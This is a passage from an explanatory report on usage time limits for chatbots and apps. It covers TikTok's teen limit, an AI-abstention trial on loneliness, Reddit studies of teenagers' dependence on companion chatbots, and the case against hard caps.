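TikTok's limit for teenagers is an older example of a default limit, one that applies unless the user overrides it. After 60 minutes in a day, users under 18 had to enter a passcode to continue, according to The Daily Star's *Leaked TikTok Court Docs Reveal Time Limit Tool Failed*. In October 2024, a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky made evidence of the limit's effect public by quoting internal company documents. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that in TikTok's own tests, average use among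 teenagers fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

The lawsuit alleges that TikTok did not want a much larger reduction. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the company planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. One of its measures of success was whether media coverage improved public trust. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that a TikTok spokesman called it "highly irresponsible" of NPR to publish material that a court had sealed, and said the company had robust safeguards.

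The 1.5 minutes is an average, so it could hide a useful effect on a few people. If 3% of teenagers had stopped 50 minutes earlier and the rest had ignored the limit, the average would have fallen by 1.5 minutes. The figure is still discouraging for chatbot reminders, because entering a passcode takes more effort than clicking "Keep chatting".

TikTok's result may not apply to every use of a chatbot. A person who wants help with a cover letter has a reason to stop once it is written, whereas a video feed never ends. A conversation with a companion chatbot is more like the feed in this respect.

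### Limits that users cannot lift

Quiet Hours lets parents with linked accounts set times when their teenagers can't use ChatGPT, but it doesn't limit how much they use it the rest of the time. OpenAI leaves the feature off by default, so it affects only families who link accounts and choose a schedule.

China's rules require companion services to offer a mode for minors with optional time limits, but they don't set a number of minutes. They do ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18. Character.AI's daily cap for minors lasted only a few weeks before the company stopped offering them open-ended chat.

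Video games provide the closest comparison for a legal cap. In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no meaningful drop in the share of accounts that played heavily. The data didn't include players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Still, the result suggests that a legal cap may do little if children can borrow a parent's account or play games that don't enforce it.

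### Two weeks without AI

The companionship trials described earlier gave people a chatbot to use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day give up AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to do so for 14 days and the other 319 for one day.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, including phones. Participants answered one survey before the trial and four during it, along with short daily questionnaires. The control group took a one-day break so that both groups had similar tasks, which was meant to reduce dropout and make participants less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

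The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socializing, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

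The average difference in time spent socializing was not significant, but the gap widened over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

The reduction in loneliness was small, at 0.10 SD, which would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Zhao and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect a larger effect, of 0.3 SD. Repeated surveys made their estimate more precise, but the published figures still imply a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero.

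Participants' written answers suggest how the change came about. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. About 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% described little or no change in their social lives, and 9% described a mixed or negative change.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialized more, or enjoyed it more, after one week tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits the idea that AI had been displacing human contact, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers assigned people to give up AI and left socializing up to them.

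### The follow-up and the limits of the trial

Two weeks after the trial ended, 442 participants answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for 14 days were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't at the end of the break.

It is unclear why the difference lasted. The two-week group said they were using AI much less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Participants may have overestimated how much they had cut down. They may also have used other assistants less, or kept up the human contact they had started during the break.

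Several features of the trial make its results less certain. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and those in the two-week group may have expected the effort to make them feel better. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. The researchers corrected for the difference in dropout and got similar estimates. Of those who finished in the two-week group, 19% had broken the rules at least once, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

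The sample also provides little evidence about emotionally dependent users. Of the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who could not bear two weeks without an AI companion would probably have refused, and might have reacted very differently to the break.

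Giving up every AI assistant for two weeks is also very different from seeing a pop-up after two hours, so the trial can't show that reminders work. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend giving up AI entirely, which they consider impractical and probably undesirable given how useful it can be. Instead, they want assistants to encourage contact between people.

### Why daily hours did not predict the benefit

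Loneliness fell by about the same amount however much time participants had been spending with AI each day. If long hours with AI made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. The reduction was larger among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so that removing it changes more of their day. Minutes of use may be a poor measure of this. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning their mother uses it for only a minute, but misses a conversation with her.

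A two-hour daily cap would not affect someone who uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day, but the trial provides no evidence that this person would benefit less from a break than someone who uses it for three hours. A cap may therefore restrict the wrong people, at least if its purpose is to reduce loneliness among people who use AI mainly for work.

That conclusion needs some caution because participants estimated their own hours and the trial excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day. The estimate is also imprecise. The published figures imply that for each additional SD of daily use, the effect on loneliness could have been up to about 0.09 SD larger or smaller, which is almost as much as the average effect. Time limits might also help with problems the trial didn't examine, such as lost sleep or weaker safeguards in very long conversations.

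Practical use can also cause trouble for companion users. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. Signs of disrupted daily life were more common when people treated the chatbot as a coach or guardian than when they treated it as a romantic partner. These signs are inferences from what people wrote, not diagnoses, but they suggest that a rule aimed only at romantic chatbots would miss some people who struggle.

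### Teenagers who tried to quit

A study led by Drexel University, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), looked at teenagers who said they were dependent on Character.AI. The researchers analysed 318 posts written on Character.AI's Reddit forum between January 2023 and April 2025. They searched for words such as "addict", "attach" and "quit", used a language model to pick out posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, then checked the selection by hand.

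The researchers sorted the posts using a standard list of six features of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with the rest of life, and found examples of all six. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't control their use, and in 40 they put Character.AI ahead of everything else. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, almost 13 hours a day, and might see six reminders every day under a rule like China's.

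Fifteen posts described quitting and then going back. One teenager had deleted the app many times but always reinstalled it when feeling low. This is a problem for any measure that only interrupts a session, because it doesn't relieve the low mood that brings the person back.

Some teenagers did manage to cut down. In 18 posts, they attributed this to new friends, a relationship or other changes in offline life, and in 17 to stricter filters that had made the characters boring. In another 36, teenagers asked other users how to quit, so at least some would probably welcome a limit they had chosen themselves.

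These counts can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers searched for posts about it. Reddit users may also lie about their age, and a post describes only one moment in someone's life. A teenager who quit successfully and lost interest in the forum would never have posted about quitting.

### The case against hard limits

Namvarpour and colleagues argue against abrupt restrictions, partly because of how teenagers reacted when characters they were attached to disappeared. Some described grief in their posts, and one was afraid to sleep in case a companion was gone by morning. The researchers prefer limits that users choose for themselves, along with the "ease of exit" described earlier. They cite research in which video game players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before leaving. In Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment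 to AI Chatbots*, Afsaneh Razi, one of the researchers, calls for ways to leave "without a sense of abruptness or finality".

Not all of their evidence supports that. They count teenagers' leaving because of the filters as an unintended harm of restriction, since the needs that had brought them to the app remained. But a teenager who had been trying to quit may have been relieved to find the characters boring. The study didn't follow these teenagers, so it can't show whether they were better or worse off.

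The most serious danger of an enforced limit is that it may cut off someone in distress. If a parent sets Quiet Hours from 11 pm, a teenager with suicidal thoughts at 2 am can't turn to ChatGPT, and the parent gets no alert because there is no conversation to trigger one. A company could reduce this risk by showing a crisis line on the blocked screen and by letting a conversation about suicide reach a safe end before the limit applies. But chatbots handle crises less reliably in very long conversations, so keeping the person talking for hours isn't safe either.

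Users who reach a limit may also move to an app with fewer safeguards. Only six of the 318 posts mentioned trying similar sites, but most of the posts were written before Character.AI imposed its strictest limits. In the abstention trial, the researchers blocked 36 sites at once, whereas a company that limits its own chatbot leaves all the others open. A law that covers every company reduces this problem, though experience with games suggests that people get round laws too.

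Finally, a cap also restricts people who benefit from long use or aren't harmed by it. This is easier to justify for children than for adults, because a company can't easily judge why an adult is using a chatbot for so long. Someone who spends three hours with ChatGPT might be talking compulsively or preparing a tax return. Adults who want to cut down could instead set a limit in advance that they can't lift until the next day. This would be firmer than Claude's quiet hours, which users can get past with one click, and it wouldn't restrict anyone else, but it also wouldn't help people who don't think they have a problem.
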